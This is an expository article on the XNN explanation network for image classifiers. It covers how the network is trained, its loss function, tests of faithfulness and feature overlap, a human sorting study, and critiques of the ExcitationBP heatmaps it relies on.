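# Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations: the explanation network of Zhongang Qi, Saeed Khorram and Fuxin Li

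## The explanation network and how it is trained

The explanation network, or XNN, is a method for explaining how a trained image classifier reaches its output. It attaches a small second network to one layer of the classifier and compresses that layer into a few numbers, usually five. A weighted sum of those numbers recovers the classifier's score for a class, and a person can view each number as a heatmap over the photograph. Zhongang Qi, Saeed Khorram and Fuxin Li developed the method at Oregon State University, mostly between 2017 and early 2019.

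In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) model their explanations on dictionary entries, which often take the form "A is something because of B, C, and D". For example, this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak. They point out that such a sentence is short and that B, C and D are themselves high-level ideas. The computation behind a deep network's output is neither short nor built from high-level ideas, since it combines the outputs of thousands of units in dozens of layers. Even if the system is accurate on benchmarks, a doctor told that a scan indicates cancer, or a pilot told to land at once, will want some reason to believe it in that particular case.

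Neither of the two existing kinds of explanation gave sentences of this form. Some researchers had visualised single units and asked people to name them, but there are thousands of units. Others had produced heatmaps of the regions behind a decision, which explain one image at a time and yield no concept that applies to other photographs of the same species. Qi and colleagues wanted a few features that hold for a whole class. They wanted to extract these from the network itself, without a list of human concepts, so that the method could also be used where experts do not yet know what to look for.

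### Origin and funding

Qi and Li presented the first version in 2017 at *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference. The organisers had added "Now what?" to the workshop's title because existing techniques still had to be shown to be useful in practice. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the full paper in 2021, with an improved loss function, new automatic measures and a study with human participants.

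The journal paper lists a single contract from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as its only funding. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the group's retrospective, places XNN within DARPA's Explainable AI programme. According to Oregon State University, eight of its computer scientists shared a four-year, $6.5 million grant from that programme to build systems that explain their decisions to people in sentences and visualisations.

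Li also held a grant of $121,642 for related research from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on AI safety. According to the Institute's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, Li proposed to estimate how much confidence a prediction deserves by measuring how far an image lies from the region of data on which the network works well. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*, reports that the first year's work was on detecting adversarial images, which someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, built such a detector from the inner layers of a trained network.

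The detector and XNN have a researcher in common, and both look inside the network, which others had treated as a black box. The detector flags images on which the classifier is unreliable, while XNN breaks a score down into parts. Nothing in the journal paper's acknowledgements connects XNN to the Future of Life Institute grant, and the similarity between the projects is not evidence that the grant funded XNN.

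### What the classifier computes

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class in a fixed set, for example each of 200 bird species. The classifiers in the main experiments are convolutional neural networks of a standard design called VGG. Such a network is a stack of layers, each made of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer below and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation.

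The lower layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so each activation corresponds to a location in it. The upper layers are fully connected, so every unit takes input from all the units in the layer below. XNN usually attaches to the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units. Z denotes their activations, a list of 4,096 numbers that differs from image to image.

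The network computes one raw score per class, the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. XNN targets the logit because a probability also depends on the scores of every other class. The adversarial images that Li and Li studied show how much this can matter. Ordinary photographs had on average about one class with a raw score above 20, whereas adversarial images had 0.01. Softmax still gave the wrong class a probability above 90 per cent, because the scores of the other classes had fallen even further. Explaining that probability would have required explaining why all the other scores fell, while the logit was enough to show how weak the evidence for the winning class was.

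A heatmap is a coloured overlay meant to mark the pixels on which a unit or output depends. The heatmaps for XNN come from an existing method, excitation backpropagation (ExcitationBP), which traces a unit's activation back to the image.

### From 4,096 numbers to five

XNN takes Z as its input. A layer of 800 units compresses the 4,096 activations, a layer of 100 units compresses them again, and a layer of n units delivers the final few numbers, which Qi and colleagues call x-features. They set n to 5 in their main experiments and to 7 in the study with human participants. The x-features together span what they call the explanation space, and E(Z) denotes the x-features that a given Z produces. One linear step remains. Each x-feature has a weight, and the weighted sum

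v·E(Z) = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₙEₙ

should come out close to the classifier's logit, written ŷ. The classifier's own weights stay fixed throughout, so XNN describes a finished network and does not alter it.

Only this last step is simple enough for a person to follow. With five x-features, the layers from Z to the explanation space hold about 3.4 million weights (4,096 × 800 + 800 × 100 + 100 × 5), which nobody inspects. XNN makes the logit a transparent function of five numbers, but a person needs the heatmaps to help work out what those numbers represent.

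In the main experiments, each class has its own XNN, trained to reproduce a single logit, so 200 bird species require 200 XNNs. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that people cannot weigh many factors at once and that a choice among hundreds of classes breaks down into smaller questions. For each bird species, they trained on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others, and gave the 50 extra weight to offset the imbalance. For each of ten kinds of room in a second dataset, they used 4,000 photographs of that kind and 20,000 of others. On the birds, adding x-features beyond five brought no improvement, and some of them contributed nothing to the sum. The separate XNNs can still work together as one classifier. In the group's follow-up, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) computed a score from every class's XNN and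 predicted the class with the highest score.

In principle, the module can be attached to any layer. Layers closer to the output have higher-level features and make it easier to reproduce the logit from a few numbers. XNNs attached to convolutional layers matched the logit far less well.

### Why matching the score is not enough

If training required only that v·E(Z) match the logit, the explanation network could match it exactly without explaining anything. The first x-feature could equal the logit and have a weight of 1, with the others set to zero. The explanation for a high goldfinch score would then be the score itself. Two x-features that each copy the logit, with weights of one half, would match it equally well. Qi and colleagues call such solutions degenerate.

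In one example, Qi, Khorram and Li trained a network with three x-features to match only the logit. The first two x-features were nearly identical, and only one of the three was positive. With the complete training method, the three x-features were all distinct.

Their remedy is to also use the x-features to rebuild Z, through a further set of layers called the decoder. For example, suppose a layer has only two units and the logit is the sum of their activations. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a logit of 4, so a decoder cannot recover them from the logit alone. The x-features must keep the two sources of the score separate for the decoder to rebuild the layer.

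The layer encodes information about all 200 species, and much of it is irrelevant to goldfinches. Five numbers chosen to recover as much of Z as possible would include a lot of this irrelevant information, so Qi and colleagues train the decoder to rebuild only some dimensions of Z. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and they call their variant a sparse reconstruction autoencoder, or SRAE.

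### The loss function

Training adjusts three sets of weights together: θ in the compressing layers, θ̃ in the decoder, and v in the final sum. It searches for the values that make the following loss as small as possible:

L = F + β·R + η·P

F measures faithfulness to the logit, R is the sparse reconstruction term, and P is the pull-away term, which keeps the x-features apart. The constants β and η weight R and P relative to F. Qi and colleagues tuned such settings by cross-validation, training on part of the training data and checking the result on the rest.

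The faithfulness term is an ordinary mean squared error:

F = (1/M) Σₘ (v·E(Z⁽ᵐ⁾) − ŷ⁽ᵐ⁾)²

Here M is the number of training images, m indexes them, and Z⁽ᵐ⁾ and ŷ⁽ᵐ⁾ are the layer's activations and the classifier's logit for image m. The formula does not use the true labels, so if the classifier mistakes a towhee for a goldfinch, XNN has to reproduce the mistake.

The reconstruction term takes two steps. For each dimension k of Z, the decoder produces an estimate Z̃ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ of the true activation Zₖ⁽ᵐ⁾, and Qₖ is the mean squared error of those estimates over all images:

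Qₖ = (1/M) Σₘ (Z̃ₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ − Zₖ⁽ᵐ⁾)²

A logarithm then compresses each of these errors before the method averages them over the S dimensions of Z (4,096 in the usual case):

R = (1/S) Σₖ log(1 + q·Qₖ)

The positive constant q controls how sharply the penalty rises near zero. The selective rebuilding comes entirely from the logarithm. Suppose q is 10 and a layer has two dimensions. If the decoder rebuilds the first perfectly and misses the second, with errors Q of 0 and 2, the penalty before averaging is ln 1 + ln 21, or 3.04. If it rebuilds both moderately well, with errors of 1 and 1, the penalty is 2 ln 11, or 4.80. A plain squared-error loss would rank the two solutions equally, because the errors add up to 2 in both cases, but the log penalty strongly favors rebuilding one dimension well and abandoning the other.

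The slope of the penalty, q/(1 + qQ), accounts for the difference. It is 10 where the error is zero and below 0.5 where the error is 2. The penalty therefore rises little when the decoder gets worse at a dimension it already misses badly, but falls much more when it improves a dimension it has almost right. Training determines which dimensions the decoder rebuilds, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

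"Sparse" in the method's name thus refers to the dimensions of Z that the decoder rebuilds, not to the number of x-features active on an image. In another of the group's papers, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues define sparsity as having relatively few x-features active per image, and they write that the training objective includes a term for it. The loss in the journal paper has no such term, so it does not penalize having all five x-features active on every photograph.

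The pull-away term, which Qi and colleagues borrowed from work on generative adversarial networks, compares the x-features with one another:

P = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( Eᵢ·Eⱼ / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖Eⱼ‖) )², with j ≠ i

In this formula, Eᵢ is the list of x-feature i's values over the whole training set, Eᵢ·Eⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖Eᵢ‖ is the length of Eᵢ as a vector. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and P is the average of its square over all pairs. For example, if two x-features have values E₁ = (1, 1, 0) and E₂ = (1, 0, 1) on three images, then E₁·E₂ is 1 and each length is √2, so the cosine is 1/2 and P is 1/4. P would be 0 if the two x-features were never active on the same image, and 1 if they were identical.

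P compares x-features across images and does not measure where their heatmaps fall within each image. Two x-features that fire on different photographs can have a P of zero even if both highlight the bird's head. F also partly works against P, because x-features that each count as evidence for a goldfinch tend to be high on the same goldfinch photographs, and P penalises that overlap.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* says that the reconstruction branch prevents the trivial solution, which is a little too strong. One x-feature could still copy the logit with a weight of 1 while the other four, with weights of zero, rebuilt Z, and this solution could score well on all three terms of the loss. Qi and colleagues argue that with only five x-features to both predict the logit and rebuild Z, it is wasteful to use any of them for information irrelevant to the logit.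 This is a reason to expect useful x-features, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. In the bird experiments, some surplus x-features contributed nothing, though in many cases several x-features did contribute.

### Reading a feature's contribution

After training, the explanation of a score consists of the terms in the weighted sum. X-feature i contributes its weight times its value on the photograph, vᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ is again a single number. Neither factor means much alone, since doubling every value of an x-feature and halving its weight would leave the sum unchanged. A positive contribution counts as evidence for the class and a negative one as evidence against it.

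Qi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a European goldfinch. The first x-feature contributes 63.1, and its heatmap covers the yellow plumage. The second contributes 15.2, and its heatmap covers the red forehead. XNN outputs only the numbers and heatmaps; Qi and colleagues named the features "golden feather" and "red forehead" based on the heatmaps. In the terms of the dictionary entry, this is a goldfinch because of its golden feathers and, to a lesser degree, its red forehead.

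The first contribution is about four times the second, but neither is a share of the logit, because contributions can be negative and can cancel part of a large positive one. The two add up to 78.3, whereas logits in this dataset usually lie between 0 and 50.

To choose which x-features to mention, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues add up the positive contributions and keep the smallest set of x-features that makes up at least 90 per cent of the total. If the goldfinch's two x-features were its only positive ones, the first would supply 81 per cent, so both would stay. Across the twelve bird species in their study, the average number of x-features kept per photograph ranged from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

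## Tests of faithfulness and of the separation between features

A list of contributions is useful only if the contributions add up to roughly the classifier's own score and the x-features behind them differ from one another. Qi and colleagues measured both properties on the bird photographs in the CUB dataset, with the 19-layer VGG19 as the classifier, and on the room photographs from the Places dataset of scenes, with the 16-layer VGG16.

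Most of the photographs in each test set came from classes other than the one being tested. For each bird species, Qi and colleagues used the 8 to 10 photographs of that species that remained after training and 2,000 photographs of other species. For each kind of room, they used about 1,000 photographs of that kind and 4,000 of others.

Qi and colleagues compared SRAE, the complete training method, with simpler alternatives. NN is a plain fully connected network that learns only to match the logit. SAE is an autoencoder that matches the logit and tries to rebuild all of Z, while CAE is an autoencoder that only rebuilds Z. Lasso takes a weighted sum of individual units from Z, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets most of them to zero. In the heatmap comparisons, they also used a single heatmap of the class's logit.

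### How closely the sum matches the score

One measure of faithfulness is the average distance between the weighted sum and the logit over the M test images:

F_reg = (1/M) Σₘ |v·E(Z⁽ᵐ⁾) − ŷ⁽ᵐ⁾|

For the other measure, Qi and colleagues replaced the class's logit with the sum from XNN, left the other classes' scores unchanged, and counted how often the classifier's top class stayed the same. The test results were as follows.

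| Method | CUB: mean logit error | CUB: labels unchanged | Places: mean logit error | Places: labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 0.166 | 99.99% | 1.03 | 94.8% |
| NN | 0.130 | 100.0% | 0.87 | 94.9% |
| SAE | 0.198 | 99.98% | 1.55 | 93.3% |
| Lasso | 3.79 | 71.5% | 4.34 | 88.6% |
| CAE | 4.00 | 69.3% | 4.66 | 88.4% |

SRAE's error of 0.166 on the bird dataset is about 0.33% of the logits' range, which is usually 0 to 50. NN had a lower error on both datasets, as expected of a network trained only for faithfulness. SRAE trades a little faithfulness for x-features that overlap less.

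The mean error for the birds is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 99.5 per cent of the test photographs for each species' XNN show other species. If the goldfinch XNN's estimate of the logit were off by 5 on every goldfinch photograph, where an explanation is most needed, the mean error would rise by only about 0.02.

The label measure is lenient for a related reason. If the classifier gives a photograph of a gull a gull score of 30 and a goldfinch score of 2, the goldfinch XNN could return anything below 30 without changing the label. An XNN that returned a very low score for every photograph would keep the label of every image that the classifier assigns to another class. If the classifier is mostly right, that is about 80 per cent of the images on Places and 99.5 per cent on CUB. SRAE's 99.99 per cent on CUB beats this baseline by less than half a point. Lasso and CAE reach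 roughly 88 per cent on Places, only about 8 points above the baseline, with logits off by more than 4 on average. On CUB both fell far below the baseline, so they must often have given photographs of other species too high a score.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) found the same problem in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They took a classifier of everyday objects, kept the directions that its last layer uses, and gave those directions random importances. The explanation still picked the classifier's top class for 97.5 per cent of images, but the mean logit error over all classes was 2.70, and the distance between the explanation's probabilities and the classifier's was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend measuring the error on every class's score. For XNN, this would mean replacing all 200 scores at once, much as Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did when they used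 the XNNs together as a classifier, so an error in any one score could change the predicted class.

The Lasso results show how well a few of the layer's own units could replace the x-features. On 30 randomly chosen bird species, Lasso had a test error of 3.70 with an average of 8 units and needed 232 units to reach 1.03. On Places, its error was still 1.31 with 1,782 units, higher than SRAE's with five x-features. Qi and colleagues conclude that it is almost impossible to select a few units that reproduce the logit. That seems right, but it does not show that the compression must be nonlinear, because each x-feature can draw on all 4,096 units, while Lasso favors using few. A comparison with five weighted sums of all the units would have shown how much of the gain comes from combining units and how much from the layers between the units and the x-features.

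### The failure on convolutional layers

Qi and colleagues also attached XNNs to the five pooling layers of VGG19, each of which follows a block of convolutional layers. These XNNs were convolutional except for a final fully connected layer. At the last pooling layer, the mean error on test images was 3.95, slightly worse than Lasso's. The error grew with each earlier pooling layer, reaching 10.9 at the first.

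Part of this is overfitting. At the first pooling layer, the error was only 2.63 on the training images, a quarter of the test error. But at the last pooling layer, the training error was 2.77, so XNN could not match the scores even for photographs it had learned from. The design may also contribute, because its filters covered one location at a time and left the final layer to combine information from different parts of the image. On handwritten digits, with a much simpler classifier, the test error was 2.04, still well above the 0.166 for birds. Qi and colleagues accept that without faithfulness, XNN no longer explains the network. They have shown the method to work only near the output.

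### How far the features overlap

The pull-away term ignores where the heatmaps fall, so Qi and colleagues measured their overlap separately. They treated each heatmap as a list of numbers and computed the correlations between the heatmaps of different x-features over the dataset. These form a matrix P with ones on its diagonal. They then defined two scores for orthogonality:

O₁ = ‖P‖ − √n and O₂ = −log det P

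Here ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P, and n is the number of x-features. Both scores are 0 when no two heatmaps correlate and rise as the heatmaps overlap more. For two x-features whose heatmaps have a correlation of 0.5, O₁ is √2.5 − √2, or about 0.17, and O₂ is −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. If the two heatmaps were identical, O₁ would be about 0.59 and O₂ would be infinite.

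On CUB, SRAE had an O₁ of 0.655, against 0.977 for NN and 0.879 for SAE. With five x-features, these values correspond to typical correlations of about 0.41, 0.52 and 0.49. SRAE's heatmaps therefore overlap less than those of the other two, though they are far from independent. CAE did slightly better at 0.630, but it does not use the logit. On Places, SRAE had the lowest overlap, with an O₁ of 0.225 and a typical correlation of about 0.23. SRAE also ranked second on CUB and first on Places by O₂. Lasso's O₁ of 1.205 on CUB is not strictly comparable, because O₁ grows with the number of features and Lasso kept about eight.

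### How many parts each feature covers

Locality concerns how many labelled parts a single x-feature's heatmap covers. CUB marks 15 parts of each bird, such as the beak and the wing, with one point each. Qi and colleagues divided the box around the bird into 15 regions by assigning each pixel to the nearest labelled point, and gave pixels close to that point more weight. They treated everything outside the box as a sixteenth part, the context. For Places, they had the outlines of the objects in each room.

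For each x-feature, they averaged the share sₚ of the heatmap that falls on part p over all images, and then computed the entropy:

H = −Σₚ sₚ log sₚ

An x-feature that always falls on one part has an entropy H of 0. If it spreads evenly over k parts, H is log k, so e^H gives an effective number of parts. Because the averaging is done before the entropy is calculated, an x-feature that marks the beak in half the photographs and the wing in the other half gets the same score as one that always marks both. The locality score therefore depends on how consistently an x-feature marks the same parts, as well as on how small a region it marks.

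| Method | CUB: entropy | CUB: parts | Places: entropy | Places: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAE | 1.97 | 7.2 | 2.72 | 15.2 |
| NN | 2.44 | 11.4 | 2.78 | 16.0 |
| SAE | 2.20 | 9.0 | 2.78 | 16.1 |
| Lasso | 2.11 | 8.2 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| CAE | 2.12 | 8.4 | 2.76 | 15.8 |
| Single heatmap | 2.57 | 13.0 | 2.76 | 15.8 |

On CUB, an x-feature from SRAE covers about 7 parts and the single heatmap about 13. Some of that difference is expected, since a single heatmap has to show all the evidence at once. The comparison with NN is more informative, because NN also divides the score among several features, and each of them covers about 11 parts. Individual units of Z average 7.2 parts, the same as SRAE, and Qi and colleagues infer that SRAE is close to the limit of what this layer allows. That inference is weak because 7.2 is an average, so some units in the layer must cover fewer parts.

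Reviewers of the paper objected that 7 parts out of 15 was too many for a feature meant to be a distinct concept. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the group replies that 6 of the 15 parts lie on the bird's head, a region so small that a smooth heatmap easily spills from one part to the next. The dataset also marks each part with only a point, so it doesn't show where a wing ends. On Places, the labels are so fine that a heatmap covering only a bed can fall on objects labelled bed, blanket, comforter, cushion, pillow and sheet.

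This reply explains why the absolute counts are high, and Qi and colleagues advise using locality only to compare methods. On Places, that comparison gives a weak result, with about 15 objects for an x-feature and 16 for the single heatmap. Crowded labels may be hiding a real difference, but the measure provides no evidence of one, so the evidence for a gain in locality comes from the birds.

### Classifying from the highlighted pixels

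Qi and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted regions contain enough information for the classifier to identify the bird. They kept the pixels with the strongest response in the heatmaps, painted the rest black, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm, and ran the classifier on the result. The test covered 30 randomly chosen bird species, for which the classifier's accuracy on intact photographs was 0.880.

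The two versions of the paper report very different outcomes. In the earlier one, Qi and colleagues kept every pixel with at least 5 per cent of the highest response. Accuracy was 0.843 with the x-features' heatmaps and 0.674 with the single heatmap. The x-features also led at the other thresholds, and at 10 per cent the figures were 0.777 and 0.548. In the journal version, they kept the same number of pixels for both methods, and the lead almost vanished:

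| Pixels kept | Accuracy with x-features | Accuracy with single heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.738 |
| 1,000 | 0.830 | 0.826 |

A threshold does not fix the number of pixels kept, so five heatmaps, each with its own peak, can together keep far more of a photograph than one. The earlier gap probably came mainly from this difference in area. Qi and colleagues do not report this; it is an inference from comparing the two experiments. If they used only the 8 to 10 test photographs per species, the remaining difference at 1,000 pixels amounts to about one photograph.

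Even the fairer comparison relies on damaged images. The group warns in its retrospective that a classifier is reliable only on images like those it learned from, and that the edges of blacked-out areas are conspicuous features. Kumar and Ahuja reject tests based on deletion for similar reasons. In any case, the x-features' heatmaps do not pick out noticeably better pixels than a single heatmap does, so their advantage must lie in how they divide the evidence.

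### Matching the output without matching the mechanism

On photographs of birds, five x-features are enough to compute the classifier's score almost exactly. Qi and colleagues write that XNN "very faithfully explained the deep network", which is a stronger claim than the measurements support. The degenerate solution, in which one x-feature copies the logit, would score perfectly on both measures of faithfulness. Matching the output shows that the x-features contain enough information to compute the score, but not that the classifier uses them to compute it.

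Faithfulness also does not distinguish between different ways of dividing the same score. The goldfinch's two contributions were 63.1 and 15.2. Suppose another pair of x-features moved half of the first contribution into the second on every photograph. The contributions would then be 31.6 and 46.7, with the same total and the same faithfulness, but the second x-feature would mix plumage with forehead. There are infinitely many such mixtures. The choice between them depends on the other terms of the loss, which reflect what Qi and colleagues wanted from an explanation and do not come from the classifier's computation.

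Language model researchers have met the same difficulty with transcoders, simplified networks that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list by different steps. His example is a tiny network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original network treats that input like any other and the outputs still matched. Such a substitute may fail on unfamiliar inputs that the original would handle correctly.

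Olah points out that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the original model's computation because it replaces only one layer at a time. XNN has more room because it goes directly from the first fully connected layer to the logit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which transcoders spanning several layers replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. XNN's explanation is also a sum, whatever the classifier does between Z and the logit.

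Olah tentatively suggests matching derivatives as well as outputs, so that the substitute responds to small changes in its input as the original does. This removed the special feature in his example. For XNN, matching derivatives would test whether the sum depends on Z in the same way as the logit does. An x-feature that copied the logit would also pass this test, so the test could not validate the division into features.

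Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, go further by intervening on the network to test separately whether a feature is sufficient for a behaviour and whether the model uses it. They studied, among other cases, a direction inside the language model Llama 3.1 that distinguishes questions about things the model knows from questions about things it does not. Copying the direction's value from an "unknown" question into a matched "known" one reproduced 0.89 of the natural difference in how often the model declines to answer. Copying the value from the "known" question into the "unknown" one eliminated only 0.07 of the difference. The feature was nearly sufficient, yet the behaviour barely depended on it at that point in the network. Che and Li acknowledge that other components may have compensated for its removal. But for a set of grammatical features in a smaller model, both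 figures were about 0.95, so the method can detect use where it exists.

They also run a test they call downstream rescue, which would suit XNN well. Someone could paint over the goldfinch's red forehead, confirm that the logit falls, and then change Z so that only the "red forehead" x-feature returns to its old value. If the classifier's remaining layers then raised the logit again, the forehead's effect would run through whatever that x-feature measures. Restoring the same x-feature should do little after someone paints over the yellow plumage instead. An x-feature that just copied the logit would fail this second check, because restoring it would raise the logit in both cases.

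A broader test would swap several x-features at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes tests that swap a random subset of a simplified model's coordinates between two inputs, make the matching swap in the original network, and compare the outcomes. Qi and colleagues did not intervene on the x-features and named causality as future work.

Such tests would be harder for XNN than for a feature inside the network. The x-features are in a side branch, so changing one has no effect on the classifier until someone translates the change back into Z. Z has 4,096 activations and there are five x-features, so countless changes to Z would produce the same new x-feature values. The decoder is of limited help in choosing among them because it rebuilds only some of the dimensions. The choice could affect the test result. When Che and Li wrote the same grammatical features into a model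 in two ways, rescue recovered 0.88 of the effect with one and 0.56 with the other. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) also warns that this type of intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Using values of Z from real photographs would reduce that risk, but a combination of values from two photographs may still be one that no real photograph produces.

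## Heatmaps of the features and what they did for people

Because people have to judge what each x-feature represents from its heatmaps, XNN's explanations depend on ExcitationBP, the method that produces them.

### From a unit back to the pixels

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, designed ExcitationBP to locate objects in photographs. It works backwards from a chosen unit as a random walk. From unit i, the walk moves to one of the units that feed into it, and the probability of moving to unit j depends on j's activation a and the weight w of the connection:

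P(j | i) = aⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ aₖwₖᵢ

The sum runs only over inputs with positive weights, and an input with a negative weight has zero probability. Suppose a unit has three inputs with activations 4, 1 and 1, and weights 1, 2 and −3. The positive products are 4 and 2, so the walk moves to the first input with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. It never moves to the third, even though its negative product lowers the unit's sum from 6 to 3.

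ExcitationBP computes these probabilities one layer at a time, without simulating any walks. At a convolutional layer, where each activation has a location in the image, adding up the probabilities at each location gives a heatmap.

The plain version often highlights the wrong object. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, Zhang and colleagues found that the heatmap for "elephant" also covered the zebra. Their contrastive version, which XNN uses, creates an opposite unit by flipping the signs of all the input weights, then subtracts that unit's probabilities from the original's. In the example above, the opposite unit would give the third input a probability of 1, so the differences are 2/3, 1/3 and −1. ExcitationBP passes these differences down through the remaining layers and sets any negative values in the final heatmap to zero, so the heatmap shows the regions that count more for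 the unit than against it.

Qi and colleagues chose ExcitationBP because its heatmaps were more detailed than those of other methods such as Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps on VGG19 are only 14 by 14 cells. They rescaled each heatmap separately, so an x-feature that adds almost nothing to the score can look as vivid as one that dominates it, and readers can tell the difference only from the number printed above each heatmap.

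### Sorting gulls and cells

To find out whether the heatmaps help people, Qi and colleagues asked 30 participants to sort images into groups. One set of images showed four similar species of gull: California, herring, slaty-backed and western. The other showed breast cancer cells of four shapes under a microscope. Most participants were between 18 and 30, and about three quarters had never taken a course in AI.

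Each participant sorted ten images from each set under three conditions: first with no heatmaps, then, in random order, with a single heatmap of the classifier's output and with separate heatmaps for seven x-features, each labelled with its contribution. One XNN with seven x-features covered all four classes in this study, so the faithfulness scores for the single-species XNNs do not apply to it. Another 14 people later did the task with no heatmap and then with a single heatmap from DeepLIFT, which traces how activations differ from those on a reference image.

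The score was purity, usually defined as the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. In a group of two western gulls and one herring gull, for example, two of the three images count as correct. Qi and colleagues used the classifier's predictions as the classes, rather than the true labels, because they wanted to know whether people had understood the classifier.

| Condition | Gulls: purity | Cells: purity |
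|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 56% | 75% |
| Single heatmap (ExcitationBP) | 62% | 69.6% |
| Single heatmap (DeepLIFT, separate group) | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| Seven x-feature heatmaps | 72% | 79% |

Participants did better with the x-features than with the single ExcitationBP heatmap, and the difference was statistically significant on both sets. On the cells, the x-features' gain over no heatmap was not significant, and participants did worse with either kind of single heatmap than with none. One participant remarked that some cells had outgrowths "that made them obvious". The group's retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, reports a 28 per cent improvement on the gulls, which is a relative increase equivalent to 16 percentage points.

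With batches this small, even guessing gives high purity. Someone who sorted ten images into four groups at random would score about 54 to 59 per cent under the usual definition, depending on how evenly the batch covers the classes. Unaided participants were therefore probably guessing on the gulls, and a single heatmap helped them only slightly. The x-features helped more, but the resulting 72 per cent is still closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect one.

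It is less clear whether the heatmaps caused the improvement. Participants also saw the seven contributions behind the classifier's score, with positive values in red and negative ones in blue. Gulls that the classifier puts in the same species should tend to have similar patterns of numbers. Because purity was measured against the classifier's predictions, a participant could have scored well by matching these patterns without learning anything about gulls. A condition with the numbers but no heatmaps would have shown how much of the gain came from matching numbers.

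Participants also rated their confidence after each condition. On the cells, they were slightly more confident with the x-features than with the single heatmap, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.083). On the gulls, both kinds of heatmap raised confidence about equally, although purity differed by ten points. At the end, participants rated the x-features as more helpful than the single heatmap (p = 0.0049).

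The study covers only eight classes, and Qi and colleagues drew all the batches from five fixed sets of ten images per dataset, so a few unusually easy or hard photographs could shift the averages. The no-heatmap condition came first, so practice could explain some of the improvement over it. The study's best evidence for XNN is its advantage over the single heatmap, which practice cannot explain because the order of those two conditions was random.

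### Whether the heatmaps reflect the network

A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with the classifier. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested this in *When Explanations Lie* by replacing a network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. This changes the output completely, so a heatmap that explains the output should change too. The heatmaps from several popular methods barely changed, including those made with the rule that ExcitationBP uses.

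Their explanation comes from matrix multiplication. Each backward step of ExcitationBP multiplies a list of probabilities by a matrix with no negative entries. A step of this kind mixes its inputs, and after many steps the starting point hardly matters. Take a layer of two units in which each step sends 60 per cent of a unit's probability to one unit below and 40 per cent to the other:

A = [0.6 0.4; 0.4 0.6], A³ = [0.504 0.496; 0.496 0.504]

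After three layers, a walk that began at the first unit is split 0.504 to 0.496, and one that began at the second is split 0.496 to 0.504. The two heatmaps would be almost identical. As layers are added, the product of their matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying C by any starting vector v gives (γᵀv)c, so the starting vector changes only the strength of the pattern c, and rescaling the heatmap removes that difference.

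Sixt and colleagues confirmed on 200 images that the methods that converged produced nearly the same heatmap for the correct class as for a randomly chosen one. DeepLIFT's heatmaps differed between the two classes because it lets positive and negative evidence mix as it works back from the output to the input.

XNN uses the contrastive version, which Sixt and colleagues discuss separately. They accept that the subtraction makes heatmaps differ more between classes, because it introduces negative values. But it does so only at the top layer, and every later step still multiplies by a non-negative matrix. In the two-unit example, the difference between the two starting points shrinks from 1 to 0.008 in three steps. Rescaling makes the remaining difference visible, but Sixt and colleagues warn that with more fully connected layers the heatmaps would again lose their sensitivity to the class.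 XNN adds such layers, so after the subtraction a heatmap for an x-feature passes through three more fully connected layers, compared with two for one of VGG's logits.

Convergence is not complete, since the heatmaps of different x-features correlated only moderately on the birds and weakly on the rooms. Complete convergence would have made them copies of one another. There is also some indirect evidence that the heatmaps depend on the upper layers. SRAE and the plain network NN differ only above Z, yet their x-features had clearly different scores for overlap and for the number of parts covered. A method that ignored the upper layers would have given both networks the same scores.

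This evidence rules out only the extreme form of the objection, because two heatmaps can differ and both mark the wrong pixels. Randomising the weights of a trained XNN and redrawing its heatmaps would be a more direct test.

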